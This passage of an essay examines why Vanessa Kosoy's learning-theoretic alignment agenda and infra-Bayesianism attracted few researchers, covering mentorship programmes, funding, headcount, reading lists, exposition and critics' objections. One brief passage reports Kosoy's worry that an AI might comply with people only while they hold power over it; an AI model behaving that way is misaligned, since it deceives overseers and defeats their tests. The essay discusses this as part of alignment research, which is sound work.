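While the prize was open, Kosoy also supervised newcomers closely. She mentored a group of MATS scholars in the winter of 2022. When she advertised for the next group in October 2023, she linked to three examples of their work and said that the most impressive example was still unpublished. At least some of the scholars' work concerned gaps in the agenda's definitions. For example, *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, which came out of MATS, is an unsuccessful attempt to find a working semantics for Kosoy's logic.

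Kosoy also reported that one scholar from the first group now held a long-term position working on the agenda. This is the only documented case of a route in the table leading to a lasting job.

She didn't name the scholar, but it may have been Gergely Szucs. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, supported a project called "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", probably from 2024. ARIA's list of grant recipients, *Safeguarded AI*, names Kosoy as the project's leader and David Manheim, Alexander Appel and Szucs as the team. If the scholar was still there, it was most likely Szucs, because Manheim runs ALTER and Appel had worked with Kosoy for years.

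The second MATS group had a worse start because Kosoy joined the programme at the last moment, for logistical reasons, and the original announcement didn't mention her. Applicants who read only that announcement would not have known they could work on the agenda. It isn't clear how many scholars she took. By 2025 she was linking to five past MATS projects, so the two groups together produced at least that many.

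She had also planned to bring researchers to Israel for a short internship, but she said in the same October 2023 post that she had postponed it indefinitely because of the war. Nobody had the chance to apply, so we can't tell from it how many people were interested.

Keeping one scholar from the first group is a respectable result, because a mentorship programme can be worthwhile even if most participants leave. Some will learn that they dislike the work, and others will find better opportunities. But the groups were small. If one person in four stays, a mentor who takes four people a year gains one colleague a year, provided someone can pay their salary.

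### The 2025 programme

In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025), Kosoy proposed a programme of her own, to run from the end of May to the end of August. She expected to accept two to four people, typically PhD students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. They would receive a stipend, a weekly video call with her and a paid two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. Applicants would submit a form and later take a mathematics test, and she would choose among them in early May.

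The projects were smaller than those the prize had asked for. A typical participant would take an existing idea from the agenda and explain it in more detail or more rigorously, perhaps proving some basic results that later work would need. This is a sensible first task for a newcomer. It also shows that much of the agenda still needed a proper write-up before strangers could work on it, even though the same post said the agenda had many "shovel-ready" directions.

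Vinayak Pathak asked in the comments to see the list of projects, or an approximate version, before deciding whether to apply, because applying would take a lot of time. Kosoy responded by adding nine examples, including string machines, the diagram-based language from the 2023 list. Pathak's question is a small piece of evidence that concrete problems matter to recruits. Kosoy's 2023 statement had been public for almost two years, but it didn't specify which problems she would supervise or which of them would fit into a summer.

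While applications were still open, Kosoy wrote that interest had been "modest". She asked to hear from people who had decided against applying, and from people who thought they might qualify but weren't interested. She wanted to know what had held them back and what would change their minds.

Only one reader gave a reason. They had put off deciding until after a learning theory course, which seemed vaguely connected with the programme because of its timing. Another commenter asked whether the agenda was connected to singular learning theory, a different mathematical approach to how AI systems learn. Neither said that the mathematics was too hard or that the work seemed irrelevant. But one answer isn't enough to show why others stayed away, and people who weren't interested in the programme had little reason to read the comments.

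Kosoy later cancelled the programme for lack of funding and suggested that people who wanted her as a mentor apply to PIBBSS instead. She didn't say how many had applied, so "modest" could mean two people or twenty. The programme had only two to four places, so a handful of strong candidates would have filled it.

Pathak had joined CORAL anyway by the time he and Kosoy published their robust bandits paper in October 2026. It isn't clear how he joined. The programme he asked about never ran, so he must have come by another route, perhaps by writing to Kosoy directly, applying for a job or going through PIBBSS.

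He is still the best example of what the optimistic view predicts, namely someone who asked about the problems in public and later proved theorems about them. We don't know whether he had an earlier tie to Kosoy or how much help he needed, which weakens the example. He also seems to have needed a position, which a list of problems doesn't provide.

### PIBBSS and SPAR in 2026

PIBBSS runs a summer fellowship that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. Kosoy was one of its mentors for 2026, and her advertisement reused much of the 2025 text and offered the same kind of project. The main difference was that PIBBSS organised the programme, so she didn't have to. She added that exceptional fellows might get a further paid fellowship at CORAL, "depending on available funding and other circumstances". It isn't clear whether any fellows worked with her that summer or stayed on afterwards.

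The largest group to work on infra-Bayesianism was Rapoport's SPAR stream, which formed without Kosoy as mentor. Aryal and colleagues give a university affiliation for 13 of the 14 participants, across North America, South America and Europe, so most probably took part alongside study or another job. SPAR and the organisation Kairos provided all the funding and logistical support.

The project had 14 participants, several times the number Kosoy planned to accept in 2025, which shows that infra-Bayesianism can attract a sizeable group of newcomers when someone offers a suitable project. The comparison is limited because building a program is easier to divide among 14 people than proving a theorem. The project's paper appeared in May 2026, so it is too early to know whether any of the participants will continue.

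### Money

CORAL's request to fund a third researcher is the clearest public record of its finances. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, posted on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, Kosoy asked for about a year's salary, employment costs, administration and conference travel. The request closed with no money raised and no comments.

The request is undated, but it had closed by March 2026. It probably dates from 2025 or early 2026, because the group was still using an older name when ARIA listed its team. The older name, Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources, is easy to confuse with the Israeli charity ALTER because they share the same initials. The donation pages *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project* and *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) Project* have the same description, of a fiscally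 sponsored project for researchers on the agenda. Fiscal sponsorship means that another charity receives donations on the project's behalf.

When Kosoy posted the request, the team consisted of herself and Appel, and she reported spending about $400,000 over the past year. That is about $200,000 per person, though not all of it was necessarily salary, since the total may include overheads, travel and the pay of someone who had since left. If a third researcher cost about the same, CORAL would have had to raise about $200,000 more a year.

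The $400,000 came from five sources:

- ARIA.
- A donor lottery managed by the charity Effective Ventures. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a random draw decides which of them directs the whole sum.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future.
- MIRI.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of such work.

MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund funded Kosoy personally, not CORAL. So CORAL had several backers, but none large enough to cover its costs alone. Such a group can find it hard to offer multi-year jobs, especially if its grants end at different times.

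ARIA now lists its project as closed. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak thanked ARIA and Coefficient Giving, a large San Francisco grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving wasn't among the five earlier sources, so it is probably a new backer. Neither the size of its grant nor CORAL's current budget is public, and it isn't clear whether the grant pays for Pathak's position.

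### The headcount

The rough estimates below separate people who had a continuing position on the agenda from those who contributed for a few months. "Long-term" is a safer description of the first group than "full-time", because there is no record of how many hours most of them worked. Kosoy is a PhD student at the Technion, an Israeli university, but describes her PhD research and her work for CORAL and ALTER as the same thing.

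| Year | Long-term researchers | Occasional contributors | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | The first MATS scholars | Kosoy and Appel, assuming that neither job offer led to a hire |
| 2023 | 3 | The same scholars and one prize entry | Kosoy, Appel and the scholar who stayed |
| 2024 | 3 | The second MATS group | ARIA's team list, without Manheim |
| 2025 | 2 or 3 | At least one | The two-person team in the Manifund request, whose exact date is uncertain |
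| 2026 | 2 or 3 | 14 through SPAR, and any PIBBSS fellows | Kosoy and Pathak, and Appel if he is still at CORAL |

Manheim isn't in the 2024 figure because he seems to have been there to run the organisation. Including him would raise the figure to four. The occasional contributor in 2025 is Brittany Gelb, who wrote *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. She may have had a position at CORAL for a time, but the Manifund request doesn't list her. It doesn't list Szucs either. He may have left because a grant ended or for personal reasons, or he may have continued with other funding.

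These figures leave out anyone who worked on the problems privately, and academics who study similar questions without connecting them to the agenda. Even if the figures miss a person or two each year, the agenda hasn't grown much. Pathak's arrival may only have returned CORAL to its 2024 size. The number of occasional contributors rose sharply in 2026, but almost all of the increase came from one SPAR project.

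### Too few applicants or too few positions?

A programme can stay small because few suitable people want to join, or because it can't train and pay those who do. ALTER had $50,000 ready for the prize and received one entry in a year, which is evidence of a shortage of applicants. Interest was also modest in 2025, although Kosoy told mathematicians who could contribute that joining was "probably the most important thing you can choose to do". She evidently didn't think a salary alone would solve the problem, because the first two causes of failure she listed in the Manifund request were that CORAL wouldn't find a suitable researcher and that the person it hired wouldn't be skilled enough.

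The shortage of money is just as well documented. It ended the 2025 programme before anyone could take part, left the Manifund position unfilled, and made the 2026 fellowships at CORAL uncertain. Kosoy's time was also limited. She planned to do most of the 2025 mentoring herself, with a weekly call for each participant or group, and could hardly have mentored 14 people that way.

The shortage of funded positions and the shortage of candidates also reinforce each other. In 2025 Kosoy could offer a summer stipend, but after that only a good chance at grants or positions that she would be "seeking to create". A postdoc with a strong record in learning theory would have had to weigh this against academic and industry jobs that already existed. That may have kept some people who would have liked the work from applying, and an observer could not tell them apart from people who had no interest in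 it. A funder could reasonably hesitate to pay for positions after the last call drew few candidates.

The number of qualified applicants for each paid place would help show whether applicants or money limited recruitment, but neither Kosoy nor the mentorship programmes seem to have published it. Without it, the best guess is that the limit changed over time. A lack of applicants probably limited the prize, although a less demanding contest might have attracted more. In 2025 the immediate limit was money, since even modest interest could have filled two to four places.

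More money would have helped only up to a point. If a donor had funded the 2025 programme every year, with four participants each time and one of them staying, the agenda would have gained three long-term researchers after three years, doubling its 2024 size. At CORAL's average cost, those three would have needed about $600,000 a year. Faster growth would also have required more mentors, and the people best able to supervise new proofs were Kosoy and the one or two colleagues already working with her.

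## Did the mathematics or the writing keep people out?

By 2023 Kosoy was receiving more and more requests for a self-study list on the agenda, yet very few people ended up working on it. Perhaps people didn't have enough time to learn the mathematics, or perhaps the available texts explained it badly. Clearer texts could help with the explanations but couldn't replace years of practice in proving theorems.

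### What Kosoy asks people to learn

Kosoy answered the requests with *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023), which she had previously sent to people one at a time. It has 15 main books, and she marks the most important parts of 12 of them. She warned that she hadn't read every entry from cover to cover and that better sources might exist. She later said she kept the list more or less up to date and used it with her MATS scholars.

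| Field | Book | Parts Kosoy marks |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Goldreich, *Computational Complexity* | Chapters 1, 2, 5 and 10 |
| Computer science | Hindley, *Lambda-Calculus and Combinators* | None |
| Computer science | Comon and others, *Tree Automata Techniques and Applications* | Chapter 1 |
| Mathematics | Kreyszig, *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications* | Chapters 1 to 4 |
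| Mathematics | Durrett, *Probability* | Chapters 4 to 6 |
| Mathematics | Cover and Thomas, *Elements of Information Theory* | Chapter 2 |
| Mathematics | Karlin and Peres, *Game Theory, Alive* | None |
| Mathematics | Mac Lane, *Categories for the Working Mathematician* | Parts I, III, IV and VI |
| AI theory | Feinberg and Shwartz (editors), *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* | Chapters 1 to 3 |
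| AI theory | Russell and Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence* | Chapter 17 |
| AI theory | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, *Machine Learning* | Part I and chapter 21 |
| AI theory | Kearns and Vazirani, *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory* | Chapter 8 |
| AI theory | Lattimore and Szepesvári, *Bandit Algorithms* | Parts II, III, V and VIII |
| AI theory | Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, *Prediction, Learning and Games* | Chapter 7 |
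| AI theory | Hutter, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* | None |

The books are followed by a video and six research papers on reinforcement learning theory, two works on agent foundations, and the agenda's own documents. The sixth paper is about the decision-estimation coefficient, which Appel and Kosoy later extended to credal sets.

Kosoy doesn't estimate how long all this takes. The marked parts come to roughly 50 chapters. At ten hours a chapter, including some exercises, that is 500 hours, and the six papers at 15 hours each bring the total to about 600. A mathematics graduate would probably know some of the functional analysis and probability already and might need 500 hours, which is three months of full-time study or a year at ten hours a week. A programmer who has never written proofs would first need about five university courses in subjects such as real analysis and topology.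 At 150 hours a course, the total rises to about 1,350 hours, which is eight months full-time or more than two and a half years at ten hours a week.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. For comparison, the makers of a beginners' video series on infra-Bayesianism spent about 400 hours between them learning that one theory before they started writing.

Someone who wants to work on a single problem needs to read much less. Direction 7.2, on planning in environments with traps, draws mostly on the four chapters on computational complexity and the three on Markov decision processes, which would take about 70 hours by the same estimate. It doesn't need category theory, which seems to be on the list mainly for string machines. Precise problems have the advantage that an expert can tell from their terms which books matter. But Kosoy doesn't match the reading to the problems,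 and a newcomer can't do it without already knowing both.

### What applicants had to know

Abram, in *[Closed] Job Offering* (March 2022), wanted someone to explain infra-Bayesianism more accessibly, perhaps through a textbook with exercises. Applicants had to be good editors with good judgement about exposition. They also had to be "capable of fully understanding the mathematics", mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis. The job of making the theory more accessible was therefore open only to people who had already learned the mathematics or were able to.

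Kosoy's 2025 programme was for people at about the level of a PhD student or postdoc, and it included a mathematics test. An online course announced that January had a lower entry requirement. Its organisers, Gergely and Kōshin, wanted participants with the proficiency of a university mathematics major, with or without a degree. Applicants had to attempt two questions, one fairly easy and one hard, and could send partial solutions.

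Gergely and Kōshin distinguished between knowing particular subjects and having "mathematical dexterity". They said most of their topics didn't depend on advanced branches of mathematics, but participants would need the dexterity to keep up. If they are right, the length of Kosoy's reading list is a poor measure of the barrier. A mathematician new to bandit problems can learn about them in a week or two, but that knowledge may not enable a programmer to prove a new bound.

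Gergely, who gave the lectures, has a mathematics PhD from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy for two years. He is almost certainly Gergely Szucs, who was probably also the one MATS scholar to take a long-term position. Under the pessimistic view of precision, we would expect those who joined to have this kind of training.

### How much mathematics does the theory need?

The answer depends on which result one wants to understand.

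| Result | What a reader needs |
|---|---|
| An infra-Bayesian should decline Omega's bet | Expected values |
| Updating in the urn problem | Fractions, or the dot product from linear algebra |
| Sets of distributions and concave functions describe the same beliefs, with finitely many outcomes | Linear algebra and convex sets |
| The same equivalence for an agent that acts forever | Topology, measure theory and functional analysis |
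| Regret bounds for linear robust bandits | Linear algebra, convex geometry and learning theory |
| Whether planning with traps is NP-easy | Complexity theory |

With finitely many outcomes, a measure is a list of numbers. In the urn, once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, each pair in its belief is the list (1/3, *p*, 2/3 − *p*), for red, black and the constant. A bet on black pays (0, 1), which becomes (0, 1, 1) with a 1 added to include the constant. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding gives 2/3, as before. The worst case is the smallest such sum over all allowed values of *p*. This calculation uses nothing beyond a first course in linear algebra.

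The equivalence between sets and concave functions also has a simple version. Suppose the credal set for a coin contains all probabilities of heads from 0.3 to 0.45, and a bet pays *x* on heads and nothing on tails. If *x* is positive, the worst case is the lowest probability, so the bet is worth 0.3*x*. If *x* is negative, heads means a loss, so the worst case is the highest probability and the bet is worth 0.45*x*. The graph of the bet's value against *x* is two straight lines that meet at zero, with slopes of 0.45 on the left and 0.3 on the right. These slopes are the ends of the interval, so the graph is enough to recover the credal set.

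Appel used this kind of picture to teach the general theorem in *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (2022), a problem sheet that starts with functions on a line. The key step is to show that a flat surface can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it. One reader posted a short proof for finitely many dimensions, using little more than the fact that the set has a unique point closest to the outside point. The proof for infinitely many dimensions needs the Hahn–Banach theorem, a central result of functional analysis.

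The infinitely many dimensions appear because an agent that acts forever has infinitely many possible histories. The agent's worst case is a minimum over a set of distributions, and an infinite set may not have a minimum. For example, the set of numbers above zero has no smallest member. The theory therefore needs compactness, which means any endless list of items from the set contains a sub-list that approaches a limit in the set.

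*Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability*, part of Gelb's introduction, begins by proving that the set of infinite histories is compact when the agent has finitely many actions and observations. The distance between two histories is γ^*t*, where *t* is the first time they differ and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1/2, two histories that first differ at step 10 are 1/1,024 apart. The proof uses Tychonoff's theorem, which most people learn in a topology course.

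There is an easier way to show that any infinite list of histories contains a sub-list that approaches a single history. Only finitely many first steps are possible, so infinitely many histories on the list must share one. Infinitely many of those must also share a second step, and so on. Together, these shared steps form the history that the sub-list approaches. A patient reader who knows no topology could follow this argument, but one who stops at the name of an unfamiliar theorem wouldn't know that.

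### Two kinds of generality

Part of the difficulty, then, comes from how general Appel and Kosoy chose to make the theory. They used infradistributions where credal sets would sometimes be enough, and they allowed the agent to act forever.

Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* removes most of the first kind by using only credal sets, "for mathematical simplicity", until its fifth and last part. It still needs the topology because its agent acts forever. An introduction limited to a fixed number of rounds and finitely many outcomes could avoid the topology too. It could still include the urn, Newcomb's problem and many regret bounds, since a regret bound usually applies to a given number of rounds, but it would leave out agents that plan over an endless future.

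Kosoy has doubted whether learning results need the most general objects. In a discussion under the 2022 job offer, Abram argued that the theory had to go beyond sets of distributions to have a good update rule. Kosoy replied that in practice good learning algorithms seemed more important than the rule. Her first learning results suggested using a class of infradistributions even narrower than credal sets. But infra-Bayesian physicalism seemed to work better with a broader class, and she didn't yet know which kind the theory would ultimately need.

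Later work fits her comment. Her thesis restricts each credal set with linear equations, and Aryal and colleagues' program handles only finite sets of outcomes. Neither needed the full theory of 2020. Much of the barrier to understanding infra-Bayesianism seems to have come from that theory's generality, and a student could probably have learnt the main ideas without it. The barrier to proving new results is harder to lower, since the analysis of IUCB, Kosoy's bandit algorithm, is difficult even though every object in it is finite-dimensional.

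### What readers said about the writing

Appel and Kosoy warned from the start that the 2020 sequence would be hard to read because it had a "math textbook issue". The posts introduced many new concepts that depended on one another, and nobody could take them in at one sitting. They arranged a group reading on a chat server and hoped to find collaborators there.

Many readers seem to have stopped early. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Infra-Bayesianism*, shows 111 points and 62 comments for the introduction, 41 and 20 for the first technical post, and 22 and 7 for the next, although all three appeared within a day. These numbers exaggerate the loss, because technical posts usually score lower and people can read a post without voting or commenting, but they are consistent with what readers reported.

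Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who wrote a summary of the sequence in January 2021, found it very dense. He attributed this to the complexity of the theory and its unexplained links to earlier research, rather than to a lack of intuitive explanation, which he thought Appel and Kosoy were good at. He didn't know enough measure theory and functional analysis to follow everything without constantly looking things up.

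The 2022 job offer was a response to the same problem. Abram had talked to several people who had "bounced off" the existing texts and was tempted to call the experience nearly universal. Abram had worked carefully through the first three posts and reread the notes more than once, but still couldn't apply the ideas with confidence.

Replies to the advertisement were similar. One reader had read four posts and still couldn't say in words what an inframeasure was. They had first assumed that the sequence described an established theory, looked for videos about it and found none, then realised that it was original research. Another reader wanted a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages, between the informal summaries and the full sequence.

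The most informative reply came from a reader with a background in mathematics who had once been excited about mathematical alignment research. This reader had also given up on the theory, and said it was hard to tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. Given the reader's background, poor exposition is a more likely explanation than unfamiliar mathematics, though doubts about the value of the work clearly contributed too.

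Another reader's case separates the mathematics from the writing more clearly. In 2023 this reader commented on a rewrite of the theory, saying that neither the original nor the rewrite made sense to someone who got lost in topology after the definition of an open set and knew no measure theory. The reader guessed that the main idea was to keep a convex set of distributions, discard those that the evidence rules out, and act on the worst case among the rest, but suspected that this was wrong without knowing why. The reader also asked whether the heavy mathematics was really necessary.

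The guess is close, but it leaves out the constant that records what the agent would have received on branches that didn't happen. The urn example shows why the constant matters, using only fractions. A small enough example could have answered this reader's question, so the missing mathematics wasn't the real obstacle. A reader who wanted to prove the general theorem would still have needed the topology.

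Appel and Kosoy eventually agreed with the critics and added a note to the introduction advising newcomers to start with Gelb's sequence, because their own sequence used obsolete notation and wasn't "optimized for pedagogy". Appel had already written that he could explain many of the later posts better from scratch, since he kept finding simpler ways to see the results. He was working on a "living textbook" that he would keep updating, but the forum's index doesn't list one.

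### Attempts to explain it better

| Date | Text or course | What it changed | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Shimi's summary | Used finite cases to reduce the theory to linear algebra | 61 | 0 |
| September 2022 | *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* | Let readers derive the theory themselves | 62 | 10 |
| September 2022 | Beginners' video series | Explained the background first | 140 | 6 |
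| August 2023 | "Untangling" rewrite | Replaced most of the notation | 29 | 22 |
| October 2024 | Kosoy's video lectures | Covered the whole agenda | 78 | 0 |
| January 2025 | Online learning theory course | Offered live teaching and weekly problems | 63 | 33 |
| May to December 2025 | Gelb's five main posts | Started from standard theory and used credal sets | 16 to 57 each | 0 to 8 each |

The LessWrong points and comments show at least that people wanted explanations, since the beginners' video series got more points than the sequence it explained. But points and comments don't show how many people finished any of these texts.

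For some readers, the first explanation that worked was a podcast interview. Filan (2021) began by asking Kosoy to say in a nutshell what infra-Bayesianism was, and had her introduce each idea in conversation. A reader of the job offer remembered the episode as probably the first thing on the subject they hadn't given up on. A podcast can convey the motivation well, but it doesn't teach listeners to prove theorems.

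The advertisement for a communicator reached some people with the right training. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared it on a chat server for category theorists a day after it appeared. Rogers said that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could currently use, and that the advertisement gave little detail about the topic. The server's archive shows no replies, but this is only weak evidence of indifference because interested people could have applied privately.

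The advertisement apparently led to a hire. When a reader later asked whether it had, and whether the person had gone on to produce anything, someone answered "Yes" without giving a name. The hire may have been Gelb, who helped with the 2022 video series. According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, MIRI first commissioned the work that became her sequence, and she continued it at CORAL. If she was the hire, more than three years passed between the advertisement and the first post of her sequence, which Appel and Kosoy now recommend.

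*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* was for people who wanted to prove things themselves. Appel reasoned that people can learn only so much about a theory by reading about it without applying it. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions, proof sketches and commentary, and several other people tested the problems. At least two readers worked through most of the sheet and posted their solutions, which is a better sign of learning than a high number of points. Six months later, Viktoria Malyasova, the most active tester, published a piece on games in large populations, a subject close to one of the ALTER prize's topics. It isn't clear how much the exercises contributed to that piece.

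The sheet ends with the theorem that links sets to concave functions, which Appel admitted was some distance from most of the later work. He promised further sheets, but the forum's index lists only the first. One reader pointed out that people without a mathematical background would need a guide to writing proofs, or they might think they had proved something when they hadn't. Another asked for a list of open problems and for peer-reviewed papers, because work that academics could cite might attract more researchers. Both came later, in 2023 and 2025.

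In March 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. That August, a LessWrong user called Lorxus condensed the theory into 28 pages in the "Untangling" rewrite. Readers still needed linear algebra, basic topology and a little measure theory, so the rewrite improved the writing but left most of the mathematical barrier in place. Lorxus later added a link to a less technical companion piece.

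Lorxus also posted a submission to the ALTER prize the day before entries closed. It was presumably the only entry ALTER received, so the one outsider known to have competed had first put serious work into understanding the theory. A clearer text might have saved Lorxus some time, but it would not have lowered the standard for winning.

The 2025 online course instead taught the standard subjects on which the agenda builds. Gergely and Kōshin planned six weeks of lectures, discussions and problem sets, at about four hours a week. That was enough time to introduce bandits and decision processes, but the organisers left infra-Bayesianism itself for possible later courses. Participants paid $200, and ARIA funded a full refund for those who attended every week and completed the course. The organisers called it a trial to gauge interest, but the number of applicants isn't public.

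It was probably also the course that one reader wanted to finish before deciding about Kosoy's 2025 programme, which never ran.

### The newer introduction

Gelb's sequence deals with several of the old complaints. It opens with the bet against Omega, which a reader can check with a few multiplications. One early reader called this the best explanation they had seen. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, the second part, covers the standard theory first, so that readers can see what each new definition replaces, and puts the more technical proofs in a separate post.

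By LessWrong's estimates, Gelb's five main posts take 79 minutes to read and their proofs another 24, compared with 82 and 153 minutes for the first three posts of 2020. These estimates are far too low for anyone who wants to follow the formulas, and Gelb doesn't prove everything proved in the older posts. Still, her readers have much less proof to work through before they can use the ideas.

The comments suggest that some people read closely. One reader noticed a mistake in how the third part described the set of policies. Others questioned the definition of regret, and one proposed an alternative but withdrew it after Kosoy explained that it didn't deal with nonrealizability. These readers understood enough to argue about the definitions, which few did in the comments on the older summaries. But most of them seem to have already known a lot of mathematics.

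*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* (December 2025), an organiser's account of a five-week research programme on alignment, offers another sign of uptake. About half of the 298 applicants had PhDs, but only about 15 people took part, largely because the programme started two weeks late. The organiser says it was late partly because writing research guides required far more preliminary reading and mathematics than expected. Next time, the organiser planned to start with a simple reading list and links to Gelb's sequence and the *Infra-Exercises*. The applicants had signed up for alignment research in general, so their number is weak evidence of demand for Kosoy's agenda, but it does show that many people with advanced degrees will apply for theoretical work on alignment.

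### Did more people join once the texts improved?

The timing offers some evidence that the writing mattered. Kosoy's first MATS group began a few months after the exercises and the video series appeared, and one of its members stayed. But Kosoy also mentored those scholars, which probably helped them more than any text. Her own lectures came out in October 2024, but interest in her mentorship programme was only modest four months later.

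The clearest rise came in spring 2026, a few months after Gelb finished, when the SPAR stream attracted 14 participants. Aryal and colleagues cite Gelb's work in their paper, so the sequence may well have helped them, but it can't have been their only source. The published contents of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* include Newcomb's problem, which the participants tested, but don't mention the update rule, which their program also needed. They probably learnt the rule from the older posts or from their mentor.

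The project also differed from earlier ones in having a mentor and outside funding, and in asking participants to write a program for finite cases, where linear algebra is enough. Any of these differences could explain why so many people joined. The easier task may have mattered at least as much as the clearer text, because people could contribute without proving a new theorem.

In October 2025, a set of lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers added to the teaching material. By then, newcomers had a far better choice of texts than in 2020, but they still had few places to apply after reading them.

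## Did people stay away because they doubted that the work would matter?

Kosoy restated the agenda in 2023 partly because its technical work had left people confused about the agenda's purpose. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she wrote that she kept having to explain in private how the mathematics fitted into the bigger picture. She acknowledged that without this explanation it wasn't clear why infra-Bayesianism, which many people took for the whole agenda, mattered for alignment.

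Before interviewing Kosoy in April 2022, Filan asked people what they wanted to know. He told her that many seemed to be putting off reading her posts because they looked mathematical and the benefit was unclear. She answered that nonrealizability also comes up when an agent modifies itself or tries to build agents smarter than itself. The last case resembles the position of people who build advanced AI. She presented these as questions the theory might help with, but didn't explain how answering them would make any particular system safer.

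### What each problem is for

Kosoy's general reply to such doubts is that if we don't understand some aspect of agency, an AI without it is probably too weak and an AI with it is probably unaligned. The claim about weakness is plausible for something as basic as learning. It is harder to believe that it holds for every topic on her list, since an AI might defend people well without a good answer to Newcomb's problem.

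The claim about misalignment assumes that a small gap in understanding can cause more than a small fault that people could notice and correct. Otherwise, nobody would need a complete theory first. Kosoy expects more serious faults. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she said that human values are a tiny part of the space of possible values, and that blind trial and error could produce highly capable agents long before anyone knows how to align them. Someone who agrees with her has a reason to want a theory of agency, but would need a further argument to think that credal sets belong in it.

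Her proposed alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, makes a better case that the work would matter because it would use solutions to several of the problems. For each hypothesis about the world, the AI would look for all the agents in it, identify its user among them and infer that user's utility function. It would then choose the policy with the best expected result for the user across all the hypotheses. Finding agents and inferring their goals requires a measure such as ADAM. Searching for the user in a world described from outside requires infra-Bayesian physicalism. The designers would also need something like a regret bound to know whether the AI could learn a person's values from a realistic amount of data.

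A newcomer can see from this why someone would work on ADAM. But the argument depends on the protocol, which Kosoy called "still fairly speculative". If the protocol fails, the problems may still matter, but each one will need a new justification.

### Ideal agents and real ones

Perhaps the most detailed criticism came from someone who had tried to join the research, a scholar in Kosoy's first MATS group with a background in pure mathematics. The scholar published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in February 2023, near the end of a three-and-a-half-month fellowship.

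The reviewer first used chess to explain why a theory of ideal agents might help. It would be very hard to predict the moves of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, by studying its neural network, or Garry Kasparov's by studying his neurons. But both play roughly like minimax, the perfect strategy, which no computer is fast enough to run. One can prove that minimax never falls for a well-known four-move trap, and then expect that AlphaZero and Kasparov won't either.

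This only works if the real player is close to the ideal one, and the reviewer doubted that the first dangerous AI would be. It might be about as capable as Napoleon and the nuclear physicist Edward Teller combined, and able to copy itself. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind, but knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents would hardly have helped British generals predict his movements or his schoolteacher raise a more peaceful man. The reviewer expected early transformative AI to be a similar but more alien jumble of heuristics.

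The Napoleon comparison is a convincing objection to theorems about what an ideal agent would do. It doesn't apply to impossibility results, such as the one about password games, because they cover every agent, however messy. But a proof of alignment has to be a positive guarantee about a particular design, and the objection holds for guarantees of that kind.

Kosoy described three ways the theory could still affect real systems. Researchers might develop a theory of deep learning and combine it with hers, or use her theory to design new algorithms that they understand from the start. They might also reason by analogy, as they already do with deep Q-learning, which resembles a simpler algorithm that has a solid theory.

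The reviewer found the first two unlikely. The reviewer thought that even a successful theory of the human brain would describe something very different from an ideal agent, and that the same was probably true of deep learning. Kosoy notes that theorems show some data are such that no algorithm can feasibly learn from them, so neural networks must succeed because real-world data have some helpful property, which nobody has described mathematically. Her theory can't connect with neural networks in the first way until someone describes that property. The analogy route requires less but gives weaker assurance, because an algorithm can resemble a safe one and still differ in a way that makes it unsafe.

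Many empirical researchers think they can manage without such a theory. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (31 December 2023), Kosoy describes their plan as finding an advance in capability, aligning the new system, testing it and repeating. She objects that the tests may be misleading, since an AI might go along with people's wishes only while they have power over it.

A reader of Kosoy's post suspected "mathophilia or maybe physics envy". The reader thought that machine learning and psychology are more useful for alignment, and that they use mathematics without needing provable statements of their problems. Kosoy had already answered critics who doubt that her kind of theory is possible, saying that a competent civilisation would at least seriously attempt it before trying anything else. That seems right for a civilisation that can control the pace of AI development, but an individual choosing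 a career can't control it. Kosoy accepted that the argument was only suggestive.

In spring 2025 another theorist, who agreed that alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agency, asked what infra-Bayesianism could do for large language models. The theorist guessed that any competitive version would be a change to fine-tuning that made the models generalise more cautiously. In that case, few of the theorems would carry over. Kosoy replied that she didn't usually see safer language-model agents as a viable route to aligned AI. She also declined to speculate in public about rough-and-ready implementations, because she thought the information could be dangerous. The theorist accepted this but said the discussion couldn't go further.

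In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, Kosoy recommends solving the theoretical problems in an order that leaves results with direct uses in AI capabilities until as late as possible. This is sensible if such results are dangerous, but it makes recruitment harder, because sceptics who want to see the theory improve a real system are asking for something she would prefer to delay.

### Is there enough time?

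MIRI once argued for theory partly because people could start on it early. By December 2023 it had turned to outreach and policy because, according to Kosoy, it believed there was no longer time to develop the theory. MIRI's researchers had spent years on mathematical work of this kind, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the change. MIRI was also still supporting Kosoy, which suggests that it doubted theory in general rather than her agenda in particular.

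Kosoy's own dated statements on timing show less change:

| Date | What she said about the time available |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | She was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but it was much harder to say whether it would arrive in time |
| Early December 2023 | AI that threatens human existence was still "multiple decades" away, and forecasts of ten years or less were "a little extreme" |
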